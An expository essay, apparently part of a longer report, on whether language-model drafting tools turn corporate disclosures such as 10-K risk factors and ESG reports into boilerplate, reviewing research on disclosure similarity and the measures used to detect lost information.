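# Do Language Model Drafting Tools Turn Institutional Disclosures into Boilerplate?

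## What makes a disclosure informative, and what makes it boilerplate?

A disclosure is a text that an institution publishes, by duty or by choice, so that outsiders can judge its condition, conduct or risks. A listed company's annual report is the most familiar example. Governments require such texts because outsiders often cannot get the facts otherwise. The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards apply in much of the world outside the United States, explains in its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* that many investors and lenders cannot make a company answer their questions, so they must rely on what it publishes for everyone.

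A disclosure rule works only if readers learn something from the text that they could not have assumed. A company that writes "competition could reduce our sales" may have met its duty, but its readers learn nothing new about the company. Lawyers and accountants call such text boilerplate, and they complained about it long before language models, the software behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, could write a usable paragraph. Many institutions now draft with this software, and the worry is that their disclosures will become more alike and less informative, though either change can happen without the other.

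### The documents and their readers

Most research on the subject concerns companies listed on US stock exchanges. Much of it examines the 10-K, the annual report that these companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. SEC rules fix the order of the report's topics, which the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* explains for ordinary investors. Two sections of the 10-K are mostly prose. The risk factors section lists what could harm the company or its securities, generally in order of importance. Some of these risks affect the whole economy, others an industry or region, and a few only the company. In Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), managers explain the year's results and the trends and uncertainties that could affect later results.

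The company writes the 10-K, often with outside lawyers. Its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements. SEC staff review filings and may send the company comments, but the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of any 10-K.

Companies also speak to investors in earnings calls, where managers read prepared remarks on results and then answer analysts' questions. Sustainability reports cover matters such as emissions, working conditions and human rights. *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (Chiu, 2025) recounts how lawmakers in the UK and the EU have added one reporting duty after another. For example, large UK companies must explain how their directors took employees and other stakeholders into account, and many must describe what they do about slavery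 in their supply chains. Public bodies publish disclosures too. A city that sells bonds describes its finances to lenders, and an agency accounts for its year's work to the legislature. Findings about listed companies' filings may not hold for these public bodies.

Few shareholders read an entire 10-K. Chiu describes a "reporting chain" of people and firms who read on others' behalf: fund managers, analysts, rating agencies, journalists, advisers on shareholder votes, and, lately, social-media personalities who give investment tips. Regulators read the same texts to find omissions and misstatements. Readers differ in how much they already know, so an analyst who has followed a company for ten years may learn nothing from a paragraph that is news to a retiree with fifty shares.

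### What a language model does when it drafts

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text until it can estimate which words are likely to come next in a passage. The model then writes a word or part of a word at a time, starting from the user's instructions and any documents the user supplies. A company's private facts can enter the draft only through those instructions and documents, or through company files that someone has connected to the model.

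Suppose an employee of a grocery chain asks a language model for a risk factor about cyberattacks and supplies nothing else. The model can return a fluent paragraph about customer data, payment systems and damage to reputation, because writing about cyberattacks commonly covers them. It cannot mention the outdated checkout software in the forty stores the chain bought last spring. If the employee had pasted in the security team's report, the paragraph could have been as specific as the report.

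Companies seldom write a disclosure from scratch. A drafter can give the model last year's section and this year's figures and ask for an update. The new version will probably keep much of the old structure and wording, and whether it reflects changes in the business depends on whether someone told the model about them.

The lightest use is editing, where a manager writes the paragraph and the model shortens it or corrects the grammar. The facts come from the manager, but the edit can remove some of them. For example, "our Leeds warehouse flooded twice in March" may become "weather events affected certain facilities". Chiu also describes using the software before any writing, to sort raw material such as customer complaints and press coverage so that people can see what they have to report.

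AI-drafted text is text that a language model wrote wholly or partly, whether or not people edited it afterwards. The term covers both the grocer's cyberattack paragraph and a careful MD&A in which a model rephrased a few sentences, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally informative.

### Alike and empty are different things

Boilerplate is text that could appear unchanged in many institutions' disclosures and so gives readers little information about any one of them. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, apply almost the same test to what UK listed companies write about AI in their annual reports, using a language model to sort passages into three grades. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate passage identifies an area, as in "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations",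 but leaves out how the harm would occur or what the company is doing about it. To reach the top grade, a company might report that it had set aside £5 million to make three named kinds of system comply with a particular law by a particular date.

In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, and only 4.3% earned the top grade for it. The grading was somewhat harsh, since Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the most common grade among its passages, so one detailed paragraph among several vague ones did not raise a report's grade. They, too, studied what companies write about AI, regardless of who or what drafted it.

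The top grade differs from the bottom one largely in specificity, which is the amount of detail, such as names, places, amounts and dates, that ties a text to one institution. Researchers like specificity because it is easy to see on the page, but a company can add specific details, such as the street address of its head office, without making its disclosure more informative.

A disclosure is informative to the extent that reading it should change a reader's beliefs about the institution. It may change only how confident the reader is in those beliefs. The IFRS Foundation counts information as useful if it confirms an earlier estimate or helps with a new one. How informative a disclosure is depends on what the reader already knew and on what other companies write.

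A small calculation shows how. Suppose that one manufacturer in ten has serious trouble with its supplies, and that a reader cannot tell which. If all manufacturers write "supply disruptions could harm our business", a reader who finds the sentence should still put the chance of trouble at 10%. Now take another sentence, "we depend on a few suppliers for key parts", and suppose that 90% of the troubled companies print it but only 10% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of trouble at a company that prints it is

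(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The reader has learned a good deal from the sentence. But if it is then added to a popular template, and half of the untroubled companies print it too, the chance that a company printing it is troubled falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. The troubled companies have not changed a word, and their sentence is still true, but it has lost most of its value as a warning. People who check filings one at a time can't detect this harm.

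A practical version of the same test comes from JD Supra's *Drafting Risk Factors in a New AI Era*, which raises the question of whether an AI tool could generate accurate risk factors for a particular company, so that the company wouldn't need to write any. If a tool could do this from public sources, readers could get the substance of the section without the company's help. The company would then add only its legal responsibility for the statement, which has some value, but less than new information would.

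Homogenization is a rise in the similarity of different institutions' disclosures, in wording or in meaning. It is tempting to treat it as a loss of information under another name. Four invented sentences show why that is a mistake. Here are two companies on the subject of interest rates:

> "Our floating-rate debt was $40 million at year end. A one-point rise in interest rates would cost us $0.4 million a year."

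> "Our floating-rate debt was $900 million at year end. A one-point rise in interest rates would cost us $9 million a year."

The wording is nearly identical, and a lender learns exactly what a lender wants to know. Two other companies write with more individuality:

> "Shifts in the cost of borrowing may weigh on our results."

> "Like any business, we live with credit markets that can turn, and not always in our favor."

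These two have almost no words in common, and both are uninformative. Researchers have formulas for measuring how similar two texts are, but a formula that compares only wording would rank these pairs in the wrong order for anyone looking for boilerplate.

Whether a disclosure is boilerplate depends mostly on how many other institutions could truthfully make it, and much less on how many have used the same words. For example, auditors use standard language when they have "substantial doubt" that a company can stay in business for another year. That language is still informative because most companies could not truthfully print it, and shareholders who see it for the first time may well sell.

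### The case for standard wording

Comparability is how easily a reader can compare one institution's disclosure with another's. Investors need it because they choose among companies. A retailer's 4% sales growth means little to them until they know how its rivals did. The two debt sentences above are comparable because the companies used the same measure and the same wording. If one had reported the effect of a one-point rise and the other the effect of a "severe but plausible" one, a reader would have learned less from the pair, even if each company had worded its own sentence carefully.

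The IFRS Foundation's framework limits this argument. It states that "Comparability is not uniformity", and that like things must look alike and different things must look different. A standard sentence that hides a difference between two companies makes them harder to compare. Evidence from annual reports supports the distinction. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2014) measured comparability and boilerplate separately for more than 15,000 companies outside the United States from 1998 to 2011. Boilerplate fell when countries made international accounting standards compulsory, so common rules did not lead companies to use more of it. In the published version of the study, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015) report that comparability improved over time, although boilerplate rose during the first half of the period. Comparability can apparently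 increase whether boilerplate rises or falls.

Standard wording also reduces the time or fees readers spend on analysis. A practiced reader can skip a familiar clause in a second, but has to read a fresh paraphrase of it in case something has changed. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* defends boilerplate on broadly similar grounds, in a document that small savers are supposed to read. In the more than 23,000 fund filings it draws on, from 2011 to 2022, about 80% of the language on investment strategy and principal risks came from the year before. The SEC cautions funds against boilerplate, but the paper does not treat this reuse as a failure of the system. The argument is stronger for a fund whose strategy stays the same, since new words for an old strategy would only mislead, and weaker for a business whose circumstances change every year. The 80% figure also measures repetition over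 time, not similarity between funds.

Standard wording also offers legal certainty. A phrase that courts have already interpreted is less risky for the company than a new one, and its meaning is more settled for the reader. A study by Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu, summarized by Mondaq, found that judges and regulators are less likely to fault standardized risk factors as inadequate. Yet the SEC's own rule on risk factors, Item 105 of Regulation S-K (as reproduced by FindLaw), discourages presenting risks that "could apply generically to any registrant".

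### The case against it

The simplest objection to boilerplate is that readers want to know about the particular company. The IFRS Foundation lists among its principles for good communication that entity-specific information is more useful than standardized description, which it calls "boilerplate." Generic text also makes specific information harder to find. If a company mentions the loss of its largest customer on page nine of fifteen, between earthquakes and changes in tax law, many readers will miss it.

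Boilerplate may cost companies money when they sell securities. According to *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019), they lose as much as $5 million to $6 million on average for each additional 10% of their disclosure that consists of rote text. More boilerplate was also associated with more lawsuits and less readable documents. These are all associations, and a company with something to hide might both write vaguely and get a poor price for its shares. Despite the apparent conflict, the finding on lawsuits can be consistent with the legal safety that Cazier, McMullin and Treu describe, because it concerns how often investors sue after an offering, while their work concerns how courts and SEC staff judge the wording of risk factors.

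Much of the disagreement is about whom the text is for. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, Atkins contrasted risk factors that managers write to tell investors what keeps them awake at night with those that companies write as a defense against lawsuits. A generic risk is clutter if the aim is to inform investors, but it can help protect the company, at the reader's expense. Atkins suggested a single shared list of risks that apply to most companies, which each company could refer to before adding its own. The idea is that standard wording is useful in one place but wasteful in several thousand copies, which seems about right. A month earlier, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) had asked the public how to revise the SEC's disclosure rules so that companies have to report only what is material,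 meaning what could reasonably affect an investor's decision.

Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a researcher's warning about machine-drafted risk factors, also accepts that standardization is desirable in many parts of corporate reporting. It adds that a text can become easier to read without becoming more informative, a caution that applies well beyond AI.

### Four questions in one

Whether language models turn disclosures into boilerplate is really four questions, and a "yes" to one does not settle the next.

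Counting the documents that contain some machine-written text is only a first step in measuring how common AI drafting is, because the count would be high even if a model only corrected commas in every filing.

Disclosures can become more similar because institutions face the same risks. If a new tariff hits every importer in the same month, their risk factor sections should converge whether or not they use AI drafting tools. To show that AI drafting increases similarity, researchers need to estimate how similar the texts would have been without it.

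Evidence that drafting tools make disclosures less informative has to come from what readers can learn from the texts, or from what investors do after reading them. The debt sentences show that greater similarity is not enough to prove a loss of information. Disclosures can also become less informative without becoming more similar, if each company drops details in its own style.

Correlated errors are mistakes that occur together across institutions or readers because they share a cause, such as the same model. Two detailed filings with different wording may still misstate the same new regulation in the same way. Chiu warns that an analyst's software may accept a mistake as fact if it runs on the model that the company used to write the report.

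## Why were disclosures alike before language models?

Companies were publishing interchangeable paragraphs long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Any estimate of how AI drafting has changed disclosures has to account for how alike they already were and why, because most of the reasons still apply.

### Three ways to grow alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell published *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a paper about why organizations in the same field come to resemble one another. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio had studied cultural organizations in New England, where mid-nineteenth-century venues offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare but later separated into popular and elite houses. Powell had noticed a similar loss of variety in publishing. Competition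 explains some resemblance, since wasteful organizations tend to close, but DiMaggio and Powell argued that it no longer explained much in established fields and that organizations often grew more alike without growing more efficient.

They called the process isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape". The online post *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices* takes its title from the paper's central question and quotes their answer, which consists of three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. When a government passes a rule or a powerful funder makes a demand, the organizations that depend on it comply in much the same way. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who trained at similar schools and belong to the same associations bring the same idea of good work to the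 organizations that hire them.

Mimetic isomorphism is the tendency of organizations to become alike by copying one another under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell described a public television station that followed consultants' advice and reorganized itself into divisions, like a large corporation. Its executives doubted the new structure was more efficient, but they expected it to impress the businesses they dealt with.

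Regulators and courts exert coercive pressure on disclosures, while lawyers and auditors who work for many companies at once exert normative pressure. A drafter who opens a competitor's report to see how to begin is an example of mimetic isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell warned that the mechanisms are hard to tell apart in practice, and all three can shape a single sentence in a 10-K.

### Why a careful lawyer copies

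Rules lead companies to write similar texts. If the SEC tells every listed company to discuss its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, several thousand companies will cover the same subject, and there are a limited number of ways to write that the checks worked. The threat of punishment also contributes to the similarity. Chiu points out that investors can sue over omissions as well as misleading statements, and that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has penalized companies for defective disclosures, including Tesco in 2017 and Metro Bank in 2022.

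A lawyer revising last year's risk factors can have more reason to keep an outdated warning than to delete it. For example, a furniture importer's report may warn of port strikes even though there has been no strike for years. If the lawyer keeps the warning, nobody will complain. If the lawyer deletes it and the dockworkers then walk out, investors who lost money can compare the two reports and argue that the company knew of the risk and stopped warning about it. Before deleting it, the lawyer would also want a manager to confirm that the risk has gone, which few managers would put their name to, whereas keeping it requires no approval.

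The same reasoning makes the list long. Suppose the importer could drop forty unlikely risks, each of which has a 1-in-200 chance of materializing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%,

and within five years it is about 63%. Each deletion looks harmless, but a lawyer who makes all forty should expect to have to defend one before long. The benefit of a shorter list goes to readers, who will probably never know that anyone shortened it.

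Old wording is also attractive because its history gives lawyers some evidence that it is safe. A hundred companies may have printed the same sentence for ten years without any court or regulator objecting, whereas a new sentence has no such record, however clear it is. Cazier, McMullin and Treu found that judges and regulators treat standard wording leniently, which suggests that reusing it helps protect companies. US law also shields some forecasts from lawsuits if the company publishes meaningful warnings with them, which is another reason to add a warning. But keeping old wording is risky when the facts change, because a statement that hackers "could" break into the company's systems becomes misleading once they have done so.

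This lawyer probably has other clients, or works from a template that a law firm wrote for other clients. Auditing is even more concentrated. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017), the largest US study of the subject before language models, found that a handful of big accounting firms audited about 77% of the reports in its sample. The evidence is mixed on whether these firms contribute to boilerplate. With company size, industry and other traits held constant, their clients' reports were about 5% longer but contained only about 2% more words of boilerplate, so the boilerplate share was if anything slightly lower. But the reports also had about 2 fewer specific terms per 1,000 words. None of these figures shows whether clients of the same auditor have similar reports, which normative isomorphism would predict.

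Companies can easily copy from competitors because 10-Ks are free to read on the SEC's website. Copying is most tempting when a subject is new and nobody knows what a good disclosure about it looks like. *Can I borrow your footnotes?* (McMullin, 2016) is about standard wording in the notes to accounts. Common wording is also safer for a company, because a regulator who objects to it has to raise the matter with every company that used it.

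*Institutional pressures and ESG disclosure similarity* (2026) compares 156 letters to shareholders from large European companies for the 2022 financial year to find out which pressure matters most. Companies from countries with similar cultures wrote about similar environmental, social and governance (ESG) topics. Membership of the European Union, the study's measure of coercive pressure, made no significant difference, and neither did being in the same industry, its measure of mimetic pressure.

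I would be wrong to read this as a defeat for the other two mechanisms, so the measures deserve a closer look.

 

Two retailers may write alike because their businesses are similar, even if neither copied the other. A shared culture is also very different from the shared professional training that DiMaggio and Powell had in mind. Letters to shareholders are largely voluntary, so regulators and lawyers influence them less than they influence a 10-K.

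### What happened to the 10-K

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence examined 75,991 annual reports (10-Ks) from 10,452 companies, covering 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. The number of words in sentences that a company repeated verbatim within the same report rose from about 800 to almost 3,300. The amount of boilerplate tripled, as did the text that companies carried over from the previous year.

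Dyer and colleagues looked for four-word phrases that were extremely common across all companies in a given year, and counted every word of any sentence containing one as boilerplate. By this measure, boilerplate made up 29% of the median report. The measure tends to overcount, since a long sentence with one stock phrase counts entirely as boilerplate even if it also contains a useful fact.

Dyer and colleagues found that changes in the companies over those years did not explain the trend. The pattern was similar when they followed a constant set of companies, and it remained after they adjusted for size, debt, losses, complexity and, in a smaller sample, the risk of lawsuits. After the main adjustments, the number of boilerplate words still rose by about 6% a year, compared with about 4% for the length of the whole report.

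New rules explained much more. Dyer and colleagues used software that groups words into topics by how often they occur together, so that "actuarial" counts toward pensions wherever it appears. Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all the growth in length, and each jumped in the year a rule on it took effect. The topics were fair value (what assets would fetch on the market) and write-downs, covered by the accounting standard SFAS 157; internal controls, covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal; and risk factors, which the SEC required companies to list in the 10-K. Text on these topics was also unusually repetitive and vague, which helps explain why the reports as a whole became so.

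Companies wrote more even when a requirement had little to do with them, and those disclosures were especially heavy in boilerplate. This is roughly what one would expect from the cautious lawyer, since a company with nothing particular to report on a mandatory subject still has to write something and can borrow other companies' wording. Fair value disclosures were a partial exception, apparently because companies felt freer to omit immaterial information.

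None of this proves that readers learned less from a 10-K in 2013 than in 1996. Specific terms, such as names, dates and amounts, became less frequent by about 0.7 per 1,000 words a year, falling from somewhat above 50 per 1,000 words by roughly 12 over the whole period. But the reports more than doubled in length, so a typical report from 2013 contained more specific terms in total, though they were harder to find. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure usefulness directly, and Miller (2017), in *Discussion of “the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure”*, advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of their findings.

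Real estate investment trusts (REITs) are an interesting test because they have an unusual incentive to write informatively. These companies own property and must pay out at least 90% of their taxable income, so they keep little cash for new buildings and must return to investors for more. In *To Change or Not to Change*, Cashman, Harrison and colleagues studied 1,910 10-Ks that 234 REITs filed for 2000 to 2020. They split each report into overlapping three-word sequences and calculated what share also appeared in the company's report from the year before. The average was about 66%, and it rose over time among REITs of every property type.

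This is repetition within one company, which Brown and Tucker, and later Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, also studied. It need not make companies more like each other, and it doesn't show that REITs had stopped telling investors anything. Reports changed more when a company had bought or sold a lot of property or altered its debts, although the effect was small. A change in debt one standard deviation above average went with a drop in similarity of about one percentage point. Cashman and colleagues also removed all numbers before comparing the reports, so a paragraph with this year's rents in last year's wording counted as unchanged, even though the rents may have been all that an investor wanted to know.

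### Other countries, other trends

Annual reports also grew longer outside the United States, though the share of boilerplate did not always rise with their length. Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured both in 87,608 English-language reports from 42 countries. The median report grew from about 11,600 words in 1998 to about 24,900 in 2011. The median share of boilerplate rose from 5.9% in 1998 to 7.9% in 2004, then fell to 5.4% by 2011.

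Over the same years, reports grew steadily more alike in vocabulary. Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each report with those from companies of similar size in the same industry, on a scale where 0 means no words in common and 1 means identical proportions of every word. The median score against other non-US companies rose from 0.62 to 0.73. Companies therefore shared more vocabulary but used less boilerplate in 2011 than in 1998, so a researcher who measured only similarity would have wrongly concluded that boilerplate was increasing.

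Boilerplate varied far more between countries than between years. Adjusted for company size and year, it was about 5 percentage points above the norm in Chinese reports and about 4 points below it in Dutch ones. Translation may explain some of this gap, since many companies outside the English-speaking world first write their reports in another language. Lang and Stice-Lawrence credit international accounting standards with much of the improvement. Chen and Li (2015) examine other explanations in *Discussion of “Textual analysis and international financial reporting”*.

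The 29% for US reports and the 5% to 8% for the rest of the world come from similar formulas, but Lang and Stice-Lawrence compared each company with others in its home country and excluded phrases that probably came from mandatory wording. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't show that American lawyers are to blame. Percentages like these are useful mainly for following one group of reports over time with one formula.

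### Sustainability reporting

Mimetic isomorphism should be easy to find in what companies wrote about the environment and society, because they had less practice with these subjects and were less certain what to write. *The Evolution of ESG Disclosure*, a summary by Yan Lin, Rui Shen, Jasmine Wang and Julia Yu for the European Corporate Governance Institute, describes their analysis of such passages in more than 210,000 annual reports from 24,271 companies in 30 countries, from 2001 to 2020. By 2020, the median company devoted over 1,700 words to these subjects, more than six times as many as in 2001. The boilerplate share rose from 3.6% to over 12.5%, and the share of specific information fell slightly.

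Lin and co-authors' figures show that boilerplate grew much faster than the rest of the text, but they don't appear to support the paper's claim that boilerplate accounts for most of the added length. An eighth of 1,700 words is a little over 200, so most of the new text was something else.

They also found less boilerplate at companies that had voluntarily adopted a reporting framework such as the Global Reporting Initiative, and lower quality where governments made reporting compulsory. That appears to contradict Lang and Stice-Lawrence, who saw boilerplate fall when accounting standards became compulsory. This may be because accounting standards specify what a company must report, whereas some sustainability rules were much looser. Chiu notes that the EU's 2014 directive on sustainability reporting left companies to work out how to report. Lin and co-authors recognize that the companies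 that volunteered may also be those that already had something to report.

The language of standalone sustainability reports was converging too. *The Evolution of ESG Reports and the Role of Voluntary Standards* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes a study in which the share of companies publishing such reports rose from 35% to 86%, and their language grew more similar both within and across sectors. The article appeared nine days before ChatGPT was released. Xia, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Modeling the Evolutionary Trends in Corporate ESG Reporting* that topics converged across 1,114 technology industry reports, with much about social matters and little about the environment.

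Some of the change in averages may come from companies that are new to reporting. According to Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds*, University of Chicago researchers examined more than 2,000 reports and found that companies that had started reporting more recently tended to write fluffier ones. If many such companies start in the same year, the average report gets fluffier even if experienced companies write just as they did before.

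### What would count as evidence about AI

A 10-K from 2026 may contain whole pages that could have come from any company. A language model may have drafted them last winter, or a lawyer may have written them in 2006 and nobody has dared to remove them since. The pages look the same either way, so a high level of boilerplate today doesn't prove that language models produced it. The vague warnings about AI that Jaworski and Sutton found in UK annual reports don't prove this either.

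Growth in boilerplate is better evidence of an effect from AI, but only if it exceeds the growth expected without AI. At the old US rate of about 6% a year, the number of boilerplate words would rise by about 20% in three years, so an increase of that size between the 10-Ks of 2022 and 2025 would not be evidence that AI had an effect.

Even that calculation assumes that the trend continued after 2013, when the study behind it ended. Outside the United States the trend had reversed in the mid-2000s, and a single new rule can add thousands of words in a year. Researchers therefore need to apply the same formula to every year up to 2022 before they can tell whether anything unusual happened afterward. They also need a separate baseline for each kind of institution. DiMaggio and Powell's theory applies to cities and government agencies as much as to companies, but figures from listed companies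 don't measure how repetitive a city's bond documents used to be.

Comparing similar filers avoids some of these difficulties. If two regional banks are the same size, use the same auditor and follow the same rules, and only the one that starts drafting with a language model begins to sound more like other banks, a new rule cannot be the reason. The weakness of this comparison is that companies choose whether to use AI. A bank that adopts it may have just cut its legal department, and having fewer lawyers might have made its reports more generic even without AI.

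ChatGPT also gave companies a new risk to write about at the same time as a new way to write, which makes its effect on their wording harder to isolate. Among the UK reports that Jaworski and Sutton studied, the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024. Hundreds of companies were writing about the same unfamiliar subject at about the same time, which is when mimetic isomorphism should be strongest, so their paragraphs might well have been alike even if people had written every word. Passages on older subjects, such as leases or patents, are a fairer test of whether the tools make disclosures more alike.

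## How are similarity and lost information measured?

Researchers who want to know whether disclosures changed after 2022 need formulas that they can apply to thousands of texts. Several exist, and they can disagree about the same pair of sentences. Take two invented companies, each with a serious risk to report:

> Firm A: "Our Tampa plant supplies 40% of revenue and sits in a flood zone."

> Firm B: "Two customers account for 60% of our sales and both contracts end in 2027."

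A drafter at each company asks a language model to polish the sentence, and the model returns:

> Firm A: "Physical events could disrupt our operations and materially affect results."

> Firm B: "Customer concentration could disrupt our operations and materially affect results."

The two companies now sound much the same, and their investors no longer learn about the flood zone or the expiring contracts. Anyone can see this by reading four sentences, but it is hard to find a calculation that gives the right answer for four thousand filings.

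### Counting shared words

A common choice is cosine similarity. A researcher lists every word that occurs in either text and counts how often each text contains it. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two counts for word i, then

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The result runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (every word in the same proportion). If the researcher counts each distinct word once, the formula reduces to the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two vocabulary sizes. Firm A's original sentence has 13 distinct words and Firm B's has 14. They share "our", "of", "and" and "in", so their similarity is 4 / √(13 × 14), or about 0.30. The polished sentences have ten words each and share eight, so their similarity is 8 / 10 = 0.80.

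The formula's scores match common sense here, but only because of choices that can look like technicalities. The original sentences share only four words, all grammatical filler. If the researcher deletes those words from all the sentences before counting, the original pair scores 0 and the polished pair scores 0.75.

Another popular adjustment can hide the boilerplate entirely. *Textual Consistency in Corporate Filings Signals Outperformance* (2021), a report from the financial data company S&P Global, uses TF-IDF, a weighting scheme borrowed from internet search. In its basic form, the scheme multiplies each word's count by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more, which helps a search engine because they tend to identify the right page. But boilerplate consists mostly of common words. Suppose that the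 eight words shared by the polished sentences each appear in 90% of filings, and that "physical", "events", "customer" and "concentration" each appear in 30%. The common words then get a weight of about 0.11 and the others about 1.20, and the similarity of the polished pair drops from 0.80 to about 0.03.

Cosine similarity's main weakness is that it ignores word order and meaning. "Margins should rise next year" and "Margins should fall next year" also score 0.80. Similarity can also increase simply because reports get longer, as 10-Ks did for years, since two long reports are likely to share most ordinary business vocabulary.

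There is also no natural scale on which to call two documents "80% similar". Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both texts, is 0.17 for the original pair and 0.67 for the polished pair. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) calculated four kinds of similarity between US companies' reports and the same companies' reports from a year earlier. The average was 0.87 by cosine similarity but only 0.15 by a formula that counts changed words, much as "Track Changes" in Microsoft Word marks them. The correlation between the two was just 0.19, so they often ranked companies differently by how much their reports had changed.

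### Comparing meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a language model computes to represent the meaning of a text. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A researcher can use these numbers in the cosine formula instead of word counts, so two sentences about flooding can score high even if one uses "floods" and the other "high water".

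This matters for AI drafting because a model that paraphrases can make texts less similar in wording and more similar in meaning. Suppose the model had returned a different sentence to Firm B:

> "Unforeseen developments may interrupt the business, with significant harm to earnings."

This sentence shares no words with Firm A's polished sentence, so the pair's word similarity has fallen from 0.30 to 0. But both companies now warn that something might happen and cost money, whereas their original sentences were about a building in Florida and a pair of contracts. The embeddings of the polished sentences would probably be closer than those of the originals, but a researcher who only counted words would conclude that the companies had become more distinctive.

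Drafting software usually chooses words with some randomness, and each company gives it slightly different instructions, so it seldom returns the same sentence twice. The wording can therefore vary widely even when the software drops the same kinds of detail for every company. A model that rewrites a competitor's paragraph may leave none of the identical phrases that a lawyer would leave by copying it.

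Embeddings capture a text's topic better than the facts it contains. The sentences about $40 million and $900 million of floating-rate debt, for example, would have very similar embeddings, even though a lender would learn quite different things from them.

Long documents are harder to handle because many embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. In *Uncovering Information*, Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2023) split filings averaging about 14,400 tokens (words or parts of words) into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens, computed an embedding for each piece and averaged the embeddings for each filing. They used these averages to predict whether the company's shares would go up or down. The predictions were generally no better than those from a simple count of positive and negative words, and sometimes worse. A method that learned which pieces deserved more weight did better. Although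 the study tested prediction rather than similarity, it suggests that averaging can obscure a detail like Firm A's flood zone. Comparing paragraphs on the same subject is probably safer than comparing whole 10-Ks.

### Phrases that most companies use

Similarity scores compare texts in pairs. To measure boilerplate more directly, researchers can look for wording that is common to a large group of companies:

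boilerplate share = words in sentences that contain a common phrase / all words.

The result depends on what counts as a common phrase. Dyer and colleagues count a four-word phrase as common if at least 75% of companies use it. The polished sentences about Tampa and the two customers end in the same eight words, which contain five four-word phrases, including "could disrupt our operations". If 75% of companies used any one of those five, both sentences would count entirely as boilerplate.

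This kind of measure is worth taking seriously partly because it correlates with things investors care about. Lang and Stice-Lawrence studied international reports and found that companies with more boilerplate tended to have shares that were harder to trade, fewer analysts following them and less ownership by large investors. These are only correlations, and obscure companies may put less effort into their reports.

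Because of the cutoff, a small change in behavior may cause a sudden increase in measured boilerplate. A phrase that 74% of companies use adds nothing to the measure, but if a few more companies adopt it, every sentence that contains it counts as boilerplate, including sentences that companies wrote years ago.

Paraphrasing creates the opposite problem. Suppose that every company in the country asked a model to reword "could disrupt our operations", and the model gave some of them "may interrupt our business" and others "might impair our activities". Perhaps no single phrase would reach 75%, so measured boilerplate would fall even though readers learned nothing more. A fall in this measure after 2022 could mean that drafting tools had helped companies write more specific disclosures, or only that the tools had varied the wording.

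### Names, amounts and dates

Synonyms don't affect a count of specific details nearly as much. Dyer and colleagues measured specificity with the Stanford Named Entity Recognizer, software that picks out people, places, organizations, dollar amounts, percentages, dates and times:

specificity = 1,000 × number of such terms / number of words.

Firm A's original sentence contains two of these terms, "Tampa" and "40%", in 13 words, or 154 per 1,000 words. Firm B's contains "60%" and "2027" in 14 words, or 143 per 1,000. The median 10-K had about 51. All the polished sentences score zero, including the one with the unusual vocabulary, so this measure detects the loss whether or not the wording converges. A related measure counts only informative numbers, not ones such as dates and section numbers. The median 10-K had about 18 informative numbers per 1,000 words.

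There is some evidence that specific details help readers. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, found that analysts were better able to assess a company's fundamental risk when its risk factors were more specific. They also found that the stock market reacted more strongly to 10-Ks with more specific risk factors, after adjusting for many other differences between companies. But risk factors were less specific at companies with high proprietary costs, meaning companies that stand to lose a lot if competitors learn about their business. Vagueness can therefore be a deliberate business decision, and a poor drafting tool is only one possible cause.

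The measure's main weakness is that it counts details regardless of what they mean. If an editor cut Firm A's sentence to "Our Tampa plant supplies 40% of revenue", the warning about the flood zone would be lost but both countable terms would remain, so specificity would rise from 154 to 286 per 1,000 words. Changing "Tampa" to "Denver" would make the sentence false but would not change the score. This is a serious problem with language models, which sometimes invent plausible details. A researcher who finds more names and figures in AI-drafted reports still has to check that they are true and that readers need them.

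### What changed since last year

A report can also be compared with the company's previous one. If a manufacturer sells half its factories and its MD&A hardly changes, the MD&A probably leaves out information investors need. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, used cosine similarity to measure how much MD&As changed. The less an MD&A resembled the previous one, the higher its modification score.

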